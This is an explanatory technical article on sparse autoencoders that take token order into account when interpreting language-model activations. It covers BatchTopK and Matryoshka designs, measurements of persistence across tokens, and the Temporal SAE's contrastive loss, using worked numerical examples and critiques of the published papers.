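# Sequence-aware sparse autoencoders for language models

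## What is a sparse autoencoder, and how does it treat the order of tokens?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal states of a larger one. For a language model, it rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that a person can work out what each entry stands for, such as Arabic script or legal terms. The usual SAE handles every position in the text separately. Since 2025, several research groups have built variants that use the sequence, arguing that a topic or a task usually lasts longer than one word.

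Papers often call these variants "temporal", where time means position in the text. Other methods use "time" or "temporal" in senses unrelated to word order. The "adaptive temporal masking" in *Time-Aware Feature Selection* (Li and Ren, 2025) keeps running averages of how much each dictionary entry matters during the SAE's training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) compares copies of a language model saved at different stages of pretraining. In *TA-SAE*, a method for image generators, time is the series of steps in which the generator turns noise into a picture.

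### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors one layer at a time. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. The main activation vector has 768 numbers in Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, two small models used throughout this literature.

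The obvious way to read such a vector is one number at a time. It works badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition: a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of many neurons. This can work if only a few concepts are present at once. On that view an activation $x$ is roughly

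$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. The SAE has to find both the directions and the strengths from activations alone, with no labels.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

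$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature, with its direction stored in a column of $W_{dec}$, and the whole list $f$ is the code for that activation. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimise

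$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero.

A small example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the dictionary has three features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. For the activation (3, 4.5), the dot products with these directions are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. If the encoder has learned biases of −5, −5 and 0, adding them gives −2, −0.5 and 5.4. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the code is (0, 0, 5.4). The decoder returns 5.4 × C = (3.24, 4.32), a squared error of 0.09. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.54 and the total loss is 0.63. The code (3, 4.5, 0) would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its total loss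 would be 0.75, all of it from the penalty. Training therefore favours the code that uses only C, despite its small error.

Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons.

### The sparsity budget

The L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active features, which is what researchers want to limit. That number is called L0 and is usually reported as an average per token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) explains that the L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that should be on, which makes reconstruction worse.

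Instead of using a penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest strengths at every token and sets the rest to zero. The drawback is that a token with little in it gets as many features as a dense one. Bussmann and colleagues introduced a variant, BatchTopK, which keeps the *n* × *k* largest strengths across a training batch of *n* tokens, however many come from each token. With *k* = 1 and two tokens whose candidate strengths are (5.4, 4.5, 3) and (1, 0.6, 0), TopK keeps 5.4 and 1, while BatchTopK keeps 5.4 and 4.5 and leaves the second token with no active features. In their experiments, the number of active features per token ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so a token's code no longer depends on which other tokens share its batch. Much of the later work on sequences uses BatchTopK with *k* = 20 and about 16,000 features.

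### Nested dictionaries

Sparsity has side effects. In the toy case, if A stands for "red" and B for "triangle", then C stands for "red triangle", and the sparser code hides the two simpler concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) discuss this problem and two related ones in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In feature splitting, a general concept such as punctuation is divided into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover. They trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories, and one with 300 features had a feature for female words that fired on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature did not fire on "Lily", because a separate feature covered that name.

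Their remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, after the nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first $m_1$ of them to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors at every size:

$$\sum_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}} \|x - \hat{x}_{1:m}\|^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. On Gemma-2-2B the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Early features have to be broadly useful, because the smallest reconstruction has nothing else to draw on, and later ones can specialise.

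At an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. Reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of variance against 72%), and training took about 50% longer. The fix is only partial, since *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. Still, a small general group inside a larger dictionary proved a convenient place for features that should last, and the first of the sequence-aware methods starts from a two-level version of this design.

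### How researchers score an SAE

Besides L0, two measures appear in nearly every comparison. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

so that 1 is a perfect reconstruction. It only makes sense to compare FVE within one model and layer. With BatchTopK and a budget of 20, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured 0.94 at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and 0.73 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

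Automated interpretability scoring tries to measure whether a feature makes sense to a reader. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, a language model writes a short description of a feature from passages where it is active. The model then uses only that description to predict the feature's strength on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. A feature for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, and one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a judge model to sort passages into those that do and do not activate the feature, so its scores are not on the same scale.

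Cunningham and colleagues warned, citing earlier work, that the models used to explain features in 2023 sometimes struggled with patterns centred on the previous or next token. A feature whose meaning lies in the surrounding text could get a low interpretability score for that reason alone. Neither FVE nor L0 compares one token's code with the next, so Bhalla and colleagues added a smoothness score that does.

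### Where the order drops out

A per-token SAE loses the order of the text twice, once in the data and once in the loss.

To gather training data, researchers run the language model over many documents, collect the activations in a large buffer and shuffle it. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, gives the usual reason for shuffling, which is that activations from different positions in one document are highly correlated and can make the training data less diverse. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the corresponding collection for Gemma 2, was trained on activations shuffled in buckets of about a million. Experiments in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) showed that shuffling was important for Pythia-2.8B with sequences of 2,048 tokens, although earlier findings had suggested that it might not matter much.

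Recent work still shuffles tokens before training. The SAEs in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) learned from a shuffled buffer of a million tokens. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) studies transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a component's output from its input. It takes at most 512 tokens from any sequence and mixes them with tokens from many others. Such mixing is sensible for a method that treats tokens one by one, but it discards the correlation between neighbouring tokens that sequence-aware methods aim to use.

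Leaving the tokens in order would not be enough to fix this, because of the loss. For a text of *T* tokens, write $z_t$ for the code at token *t* and $R$ for whatever sparsity penalty the SAE uses. The total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \right)$$

Every term in the sum involves a single *t*, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change the sum. Training therefore doesn't favor a feature that stays on through a paragraph over one that repeatedly switches on and off.

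Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, put this in terms of probability. If one reads the loss as a negative log probability, the sum of penalties becomes a product:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

A product of this kind implies independence, so the SAE's objective assumes that the code at one token carries no information about the code at the next. It also assumes that the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a document as at the end. The codes of a trained SAE can still be correlated, because the activations are. How far real activations depart from these assumptions has to be measured.

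BatchTopK keeps the largest latent activations across a whole batch, so which latents stay active for one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. The selection still ignores position, and after shuffling, most of those other tokens come from unrelated documents.

### Context inside a single activation

A per-token SAE encodes each activation separately, as Luo and colleagues stress, but those activations include context. The transformer's attention operation brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. By the middle layers, the activation for "the" in a physics article can already contain the information that the article is about physics.

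Passage-level features do appear in ordinary SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. In one short passage, the feature was active on every token. In several other places, it failed to fire on the prefix that corresponds to "the" in English, and a second Arabic feature fired there instead.

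An objection raised in 2024, before the current variants existed, may explain gaps like these. A passage-level feature such as "this text is in English" is equally true at every token, and an SAE with an L1 penalty incurs the penalty again at each token where the feature is active. This creates a bias towards brief features. A passage-level feature that survives may be on only at tokens where it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty, so a reader sees a clear theme across the passage but a baffling pattern within it. Allowing a fixed number of active features per token raises the same difficulty. If the limit is 20, ten features that hold throughout a passage would take up half the places.

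The objection came with a suggested fix, an SAE that can look back at earlier tokens. Such an SAE might activate "English" once, treat it as still applying, and use its remaining activations for new information. The objection also came with a worry that this SAE may do complicated computations of its own across positions, which someone would then have to interpret. The objection seems right about the incentive the loss function creates, but it doesn't establish how often that incentive determines what an SAE learns, and the Arabic feature shows that sometimes it doesn't.

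The more common complaint is about what the features describe. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs too often recover shallow, token-specific patterns, such as a Gemma Scope SAE feature described as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They blame the training method, which doesn't account for how meaning changes slowly over a text while grammar changes from word to word.

Token-specific features may also come from the language model itself. Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find hundreds of features for "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. They thought the L1 penalty might be pushing the SAE towards such narrow features, but that the language model was probably partly responsible. A model that stored "the" and "physics" separately could only add up two sets of predictions, whereas a dedicated feature for "the" in physics lets it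 predict the next noun more precisely. To the extent that they are right, some token-specific features reflect how the model works, and a better SAE should keep them.

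## Is it wrong to treat the tokens of a text as independent?

A language model's activations at different tokens are clearly not independent, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. It is less clear how far that dependence extends, and whether an SAE loses anything when its training objective ignores it.

### Dependence between whole activations

Lubana and colleagues ran samples from the Pile, a large public text collection, through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They began with intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of different directions that the activations use. They took the activations at position *t* in *M* different texts, scaled each one to length 1, and compared every pair:

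$$\hat{d}(t) = \left[ \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left( x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)} \right)^2 \right]^{-1}$$

The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the activations spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, the estimate is near *k*. For example, an average squared dot product of 0.02 gives a dimension of 50.

The estimate rose steadily with position. For comparison, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations within each text to make a "stationary surrogate", a version of the data whose statistics are the same at every position. The estimate for the surrogate stayed nearly flat.

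This measurement doesn't support their conclusion that later activations contain more concepts and so need more features to explain them. The formula counts the directions used across many texts, not the number used at one token. Suppose every activation contains exactly one concept, drawn from 10 possible concepts near the start of a text and from 100 further on. With one perpendicular direction per concept, the estimate would rise from 10 to 100, but an SAE would still need only one active feature per token.

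They next measured autocorrelation, the similarity between an activation and one from 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary sequence, it would depend only on the lag, the distance between the two tokens. In both models, it also depended on the pair's position in the text. The surrogate for this test replaces each value with the average for its lag, so the autocorrelation at each lag is the same at every position, as it would be in a stationary sequence. Because the surrogate still contains correlations between tokens, the comparison provides evidence against the assumption that all positions behave alike, but little evidence about independence.

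Lubana and colleagues approximated each token's activation as closely as possible with a weighted sum of the 500 activations before it. These projections captured up to 80% of the variance.

The 80% figure overstates predictability because the 500 weights are fitted using the activation they are meant to predict. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers. If activations pointed in random directions, 500 of them would still capture about 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance of another. Real activations are far from random, so 500 activations from unrelated text could capture more. For example, if three quarters of the variance lay in 100 directions common to all texts, 500 activations from another document would capture roughly three quarters of it too.

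The natural comparison is therefore a span of 500 activations from an unrelated document. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline, but their description of the projection method doesn't explain how they built that baseline. The 80% is best read as an upper limit on what the preceding text contributes.

### Dependence along single features

A correlation between whole activations also does not show which features produce it. Luo and colleagues point out that two texts could have the same correlation for different reasons. Before designing an SAE with a memory for each feature, they looked for features that persist across tokens in ordinary SAEs. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and nothing in the training linked neighbouring tokens.

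For each feature *j* they tracked the projection $p_j(t) = d_j \cdot x_t$, which measures how far the activation at token *t* points along the feature's direction. They then asked how much of the rise that accompanies the feature's firing is still there τ tokens later:

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t+\tau) \mid f_j(t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t) \mid f_j(t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j\,]}$$

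Suppose the projection averages 1 over all tokens, 5 where the feature is active, and 3 at 16 tokens away. Then $R_j(16)$ is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A value of 1 means the full rise remains, and 0 means the projection has returned to its average over all tokens.

Some persistence must come from grammar and phrasing within a sentence. To separate this from the effect of a continuing document, Luo and colleagues built a control by joining whole sentences from the Pile so that adjacent sentences always came from different documents. No topic therefore continues from one sentence to the next.

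In real documents, the median $R_j$ was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag they tested, whereas in spliced text it fell to about zero well before that. They summarised the decay with a power law, $R \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, and found β ≈ 0.32 for real documents and 0.87–0.92 for spliced ones. With these exponents, the signal falls by about 20% each time the distance doubles in a real document and by about 46% in a spliced one. Of the three papers, this one gives the clearest evidence that some document-level signal persists along the directions SAEs find.

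A projection that stays high isn't evidence that the feature stays on. The projection is computed from the activation, so it can remain high while the SAE gives the feature a strength of zero. It can also be high because a related feature with an overlapping direction is active. And $R_j$ is an average over many firings, so a feature that switches off and comes back looks much like one that fades slowly.

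Luo and colleagues next tested whether earlier feature strengths could improve the reconstruction of a later activation. They took the ordinary reconstruction and added a contribution from the code τ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\mathrm{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + W_{dec}\,(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau})$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each feature has a single weight. If a physics feature had strength 4 on the previous token and its weight is 0.07, the correction adds 0.28 times the physics direction to the current reconstruction. The weights were fitted on 200 documents and tested on 100 others.

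On Pythia-160M, correcting the reconstruction with the previous token's code removed 0.89% of the remaining error for the BatchTopK SAE and 0.61% for the Matryoshka SAE. At a lag of 32 tokens, the gains were 0.22% and 0.13%. On Gemma-2-2B, they fell from about 0.40% at lag 1 to about 0.02% by lag 16. When Luo and colleagues fitted the same correction with codes from spliced text, the reconstruction got slightly worse, so the gain depends on the true context.

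However, the gain is only roughly 0.05% of the total variance, since the BatchTopK SAE for Pythia-160M leaves about 6% unexplained and the gain is 0.89% of that. It is probably so small because the SAE's input, the current activation, already includes whatever the model has carried forward from earlier tokens, so past activations can only add what the encoder missed. Persistence along feature directions is substantial, but a per-token SAE can reconstruct most of it from the current activation alone.

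The fitted weights also differed between features. Between 76% and 91% of the weights at lag 1 were positive, depending on the model and the SAE, so most features tended to carry over to the next token. A single rule for how long features last would fit some of them badly.

### Dependence grows with depth

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, asked where in the network the dependence arises. They subtracted the average activation at each position, rescaled the result, and took the average dot product between the resulting vectors for the last token of a passage and the token τ places earlier. They did this at every layer of Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

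In the shallowest layers, the correlation vanished within a few tokens. Deeper layers had larger correlations at any distance, and in the deepest layers the correlation leveled off and persisted across the whole passage.

That tail is a constant. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each passage's own average activation, the tail disappeared. The remaining correlation, which reflects what changes along the text, grew only through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Shuffling the tokens of a passage instead removed the decay and left a flat plateau. So the long-range correlation in the deepest layers comes from information that every token in the passage shares, such as its language or subject.

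To find out what produces such curves, they trained a small transformer on artificial text from the Random Hierarchy Model, so they knew the text's hidden structure exactly. The generator starts with one hidden symbol and, following fixed rules, replaces every symbol with a pair in each of five rounds, ending with 32 tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can become any of 8 pairs. No pair can come from two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work backwards from the tokens to every hidden symbol. A symbol just above the tokens governs two of them, and symbols at the next levels up govern four, eight and sixteen, loosely like phrases within sentences within paragraphs.

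Cagnetta and Acevedo then fitted each activation of the trained five-layer model as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols in the tree, visible and hidden. In layer 2, the current token accounted for 34% of the variance in the activation at position 3, while the hidden symbol for the pair completed at position 2 still accounted for 49%. At position 4, which completes a group of four, the symbol for the whole group replaced the pair's symbol and accounted for 99%.

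If persistence of this kind produces the correlations, they should fall in steps, where the hidden symbols stop applying. From position 31, three relevant symbols extend back 1, 3 and 7 tokens. In layer 4, the correlation dropped by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8, as predicted. The steps also appeared one at a time during training, as the model learned progressively higher levels of the hierarchy.

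Cagnetta and Acevedo estimate that persistent codes explain 55–95% of the correlation. The share is lowest at lags 1 to 3, where 30–44% of the correlation came from combinations of symbols that no simple sum can represent. In layer 4, the three symbols alone explain 32–52% at lags 1 to 3 and 74–83% at lags 4 to 7, and other symbols present at both positions make up most of the difference from the headline range. The decomposition failed in layer 5, where the codes added up to 2.6 times the measured correlation at lag 1. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

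The hidden symbols behind natural text are unknown, so they used features from publicly available SAEs as stand-ins. They defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens on which it is active. Persistence and total correlation rose together across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, with a correlation coefficient of 0.86 (0.94 after subtracting each passage's average).

Two quantities that both increase with depth will correlate even if neither causes the other, so they also tried removing features. They took the 500 longest runs they found among the 400 most persistent features, in the deepest layer with a public SAE, using at most two runs per feature. For every token in a run except the last, they removed the part of the activation along the feature's direction. They then measured the change in the average correlation with the last token. The results on the Pile were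 as follows.

| Model | One persistent feature removed | Two more persistent features removed as well | All active features removed | One non-persistent feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −12.2% | −18.0% | −43.7% | −0.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −3.9% | −7.5% | −58.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −3.2% | −6.2% | −53.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | −4.4% | −5.6% | −68.1% | −0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.8% | −20.3% | −65.8% | −0.2% |

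It is almost a matter of arithmetic that deleting a feature strongly present at both ends reduces the correlation more than deleting one that had already stopped. If an activation has a component of 2 along some direction and a later one has a component of 3, that direction adds 6 to their dot product, and deleting it removes the 6. The sizes of the effects are more informative. A single feature, out of a dictionary of thousands, can account for several per cent of the correlation within its run, but deleting all the active features together still leaves between a third and just over half of it. Cagnetta and Acevedo edited recorded activations and did not rerun the model, so the experiment does not test whether the model uses the persistent features.

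### The argument against the SAE objective

Lubana and colleagues go beyond measurement and argue that ordinary SAEs have the wrong assumptions built into them. They treat SAE training as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which means choosing the codes that are most probable given the activations. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors, and taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

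$$-\log P(z \mid x) = -\log P(x \mid z) - \log P(z) + \text{constant}$$

The term with $P(x \mid z)$ measures how well the codes explain the activations. If activations are reconstructions plus bell-curve noise, this term becomes the squared error. The term with $P(z)$ is the prior, which describes which codes are expected before seeing any data, and it matches the sparsity penalty. For instance, an L1 penalty corresponds to a prior in which larger strengths are exponentially less likely.

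A penalty summed over tokens gives a prior that treats the tokens as independent. If a feature is active with strength 1 on two out of four tokens, the steady pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) and the broken pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) both have a total penalty of 2λ and therefore the same prior probability, proportional to $e^{-2\lambda}$. A prior suited to language would favour the steady pattern.

Lubana and colleagues bring TopK and BatchTopK SAEs into the same framework using Lagrange multipliers, which turn a constraint into a penalty, and the penalty is again a sum over tokens. They see a conflict between assuming a uniform budget and their finding that dimension grows with position. If later activations are richer, a budget that suits the opening of a document will be too small further on.

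They then set out to prove that too small a budget does damage. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in *m* independent ways, and the SAE can use only *K* features at a time. If *K* is less than *m* and the reconstruction error is low, the set of active features (the support) must change somewhere near that point. They call this support switching.

The proof relies on the fact that while the same *K* features are active, the reconstructions can vary in at most *K* dimensions. One feature can trace a line but can't cover a plane. To reconstruct data that vary in more than *K* dimensions, the SAE has to swap features. The main text states the result for *K* ≤ *m*, but the proof only works for *K* < *m*, because two features can cover a plane without any swapping.

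Suppose, for example, that activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and a dictionary has a feature every 30 degrees. With a budget of one feature, the point at 14° gets the 0° feature and the point at 16° gets the 30° feature. The two points are almost identical, but their codes share no features. With a budget of two, both points use the same pair of features, with strengths of about (0.55, 0.48) at 14° and (0.48, 0.55) at 16°, so their codes are also close. (A curve varies in only one way, so the problem with a budget of one comes from its bending, which the proof doesn't cover.) If activations move gradually along such a curve over the course of a text, as Lubana and colleagues suggest they might in a list of weekdays, a tight budget would split that smooth movement into unrelated codes.

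### How much of the argument survives

A prior is an expectation that evidence can override. When every activation in an article contains a strong physics direction, leaving the physics feature off at any token would increase the reconstruction error far more than it would reduce the penalty, so the feature turns on at every token.

The prior matters when the evidence is weak. Take an L1 penalty with α = 0.1, as in the earlier worked example, and a single feature whose direction doesn't overlap with the others. The loss is lowest if the feature is active only where its component of the activation exceeds α/2, or 0.05. If that component is 0.06, 0.04 and 0.06 on three successive tokens, the feature is on, off and on. An objective with a prior for persistence would favor keeping it on for the middle token. Assuming independence in the loss therefore does harm mainly when a feature is faint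 enough to be near the threshold, as a background topic may well be at any given token.

The objection to a fixed number of active features per token applies to TopK. It is much weaker against BatchTopK, which lets the number vary by token and so can use more features at the end of a document than at the beginning. Because the tokens in a batch share one limit on active features, the product of per-token probabilities is only an approximation for BatchTopK.

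The support-switching theorem shows only that the set of active features changes, which could mean replacing one feature out of twenty. On the circle with a budget of two, the active pair changes at 30°, but the codes on either side are nearly the same because the 30° feature dominates both. Lubana and colleagues describe nearby points as receiving disjoint codes, but the proof doesn't establish that.

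"Low error" also has to mean low compared with the size of the neighbourhood. If the SAE can tolerate an error as large as the variation within the neighbourhood, one set of features will do for all of it. Real SAEs leave a fair amount unexplained, and Luo and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B misses 27% of the variance. No measurement shows that *m*, the number of ways in which activations can vary around a single point, exceeds a typical budget of 20. The rising dimension that Lubana and colleagues report describes the spread of activations across many texts instead. The theorem also concerns points that are close together in activation space, which adjacent tokens often are not.

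The codes of ordinary SAEs are not independent from token to token. In the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Cagnetta and Acevedo found that frequently active features stayed on for an average of 1.1 consecutive tokens at the first layer and up to 1.8 deeper in the network. After they shuffled the tokens within each passage, the average was between 1.1 and 1.3. If a feature were active on a fraction *f* of tokens, independently from one token to the next, its average run would be 1/(1 − *f*) tokens. These features were active on 3–7% of tokens, so chance alone would give an average run of at most about 1.08.

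The same numbers partly support the critics, because 1.8 tokens is a very short run. The SAE's cutoff may make runs look shorter than they are. For a typical feature, 5–11% of runs stopped for exactly one token and then resumed, and counting such interrupted runs as one raised the average persistence by 10–44%, depending on the layer. By contrast, the projections that Luo and colleagues measured in the same language model were still raised after 512 tokens. The two studies used different SAEs and averaged in different ways, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that the activation keeps pointing partly along a feature's direction while the feature itself fires only now and then.

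So per-token SAEs can produce persistent features, and the mathematics doesn't show that they must break up the structure of a text. The evidence supports a weaker criticism, that the loss doesn't explicitly reward persistence and reconstruction encourages it only weakly. The code also doesn't record how long a feature has been active. If a physics feature is active at token 200, you can't tell from that token's code whether physics has just come up or has been under discussion since the first sentence.

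## How can an SAE be trained to keep features steady across adjacent tokens?

The most direct way to make an SAE's features persist across tokens is to add a term for persistence to the loss. For the Temporal SAE (T-SAE), Bhalla and colleagues reserved a fifth of the dictionary for lasting properties of a text, such as its topic, and trained that part to produce similar codes for adjacent tokens. The remaining features can change freely.

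### Slow and fast variables

The T-SAE is based on a simple model of language production in which a speaker's next token depends on the text so far and two sets of hidden variables. High-level variables, written $h_t$, include meaning and intent. Low-level variables, written $l_t$, describe properties of the particular token, such as its grammatical gender. In a sentence about photosynthesis, "discussion of plant biology" applies throughout, while "plural noun" applies only to words such as "plants".

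Bhalla and colleagues suppose that an activation encodes both sets, so that $x_t = g(h_t, l_t)$ for some invertible function $g$. They then assume

$$h_t \approx h_{t'} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|g(h_t, 0) - x_t\| \le \varepsilon$$

The condition on the left, temporal consistency, requires any two tokens of a text to have nearly the same high-level variables. The condition on the right, hierarchy, requires the high-level variables alone to reconstruct the activation with an error of at most ε.

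The temporal consistency assumption is too strict as stated, because long texts change subject. It also fits poorly with evidence from Lubana and colleagues that activation statistics drift with position. But the training method requires only that high-level variables rarely change between adjacent tokens.

A harder problem is that a feature's duration doesn't show whether it is meaningful. A block of code or a passage in capitals can last for hundreds of tokens, while a passing mention of Paris is meaningful for just one. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that conceptual features in per-token SAEs often fire at scattered positions and don't vary smoothly. Some of that scatter may come from the SAE's cutoff, but a loss that rewards steadiness will still favour lasting features, whether or not they have much to do with meaning.

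The hierarchy assumption doesn't fix a value for ε, and it conflicts with temporal consistency if ε is small. Suppose $h$ is constant within a text. Every activation in the text then lies within ε of the same point, $g(h, 0)$, so any two activations lie within 2ε of each other. If ε were small, the activations for "photosynthesis" and "the" would be almost identical, yet the model has to predict very different continuations from them. So ε must be fairly large, and the high-level variables can't closely reconstruct an activation unless they also carry detail about the current token. They seem to do so in practice, since Bhalla and colleagues found grammatical information in both parts of the trained dictionary.

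### Two reconstructions from one code

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE. Write $f_H$ for the strengths of the high-level features and $W_H$ for their directions. The T-SAE has two reconstruction losses:

$$L_H = \|x_t - (W_H f_H(x_t) + b_{dec})\|^2$$

$$L_{full} = \|x_t - (W_{dec} f(x_t) + b_{dec})\|^2$$

(The published formulas leave out the inner brackets, which reverses the sign of the bias. This looks like a slip, because the paper's own definition of a reconstruction adds the bias.)

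This is a two-level Matryoshka SAE in which the high-level group must reconstruct the activation on its own. That group takes priority, but it is not computed first, because a single encoder pass produces both reconstructions.

With the activation (3, 4.5) from the earlier worked example and no bias, a high-level group that gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) a strength of 5.4 returns (3.24, 4.32), so $L_H$ is 0.09. A low-level feature with direction (−0.8, 0.6) and strength 0.3 adds (−0.24, 0.18), which restores (3, 4.5) exactly and reduces $L_{full}$ to zero. Low-level features affect only $L_{full}$, so they learn what the high-level group fails to reconstruct. The loss does not require them to be brief or grammatical.

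### The contrastive loss

The new term acts only on the high-level group. For each text $i$ in a batch of $N$, let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level part of the code at the current token and $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ the same part at the token before it. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between $z_t^{(i)}$ and $z_{t-1}^{(j)}$. Because feature strengths are never negative, it runs from 0, when two codes share no active features, to 1, when they have the same features in the same proportions. The loss is

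$$L_{contr} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{jj}}}{\sum_{i} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Each fraction in the left-hand sum compares a current token with all the previous tokens in the batch and is large if the token's own predecessor is the best match. The right-hand sum likewise compares each previous token with all the current tokens.

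Suppose a batch has one text about physics and one about cooking, with these similarities:

| | Previous token, physics | Previous token, cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Current token, physics | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Current token, cooking | 0.1 | 0.8 |

For the current physics token, the fraction is $e^{0.9}/(e^{0.9} + e^{0.2})$, or 2.46/3.68, which is 0.67. Its negative logarithm is 0.40. The cooking row gives the same value because its two similarities also differ by 0.7. The columns give 0.37 and 0.44, which average 0.40. The total loss is about 0.81.

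Now suppose the SAE assigns the same high-level code to every token of every text. All four similarities are 1, every fraction is 1/2, and the loss rises to 2 log 2, or 1.39. A penalty on the difference between neighbouring codes would instead be zero, its minimum. The loss discourages a constant code because it falls only when a token's code is more similar to its neighbour's than to those of tokens from other texts.

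The contrastive loss uses cosine similarity to compare high-level codes as a whole, so it does little to keep faint features steady, although these features have the strongest case for a persistence term. If one feature has strength 5 on both tokens and another drops from 1 to 0, the similarity is still 0.98.

To make the comparison possible, Bhalla and colleagues load activations as adjacent pairs and shuffle the pairs, so each batch still mixes many texts. But each batch must also hold the previous tokens' activations, so batches are smaller for the same amount of memory.

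### What follows from leaving out the temperature

Contrastive losses usually divide the similarities by a temperature, a small number such as 0.1, before taking exponentials. The published T-SAE formula doesn't, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. The similarities differ by at most 1, so their exponentials differ by a factor of at most 2.72.

This matters a great deal in a large batch. With 1,024 pairs, even an ideal code, with a similarity of 1 to its neighbour and 0 to everything else, has a fraction of only $e/(e + 1023)$, or 0.27%. Its loss is 11.87, compared with 13.86 for a constant code. A temperature of 0.1 would reduce the ideal code's loss to 0.09.

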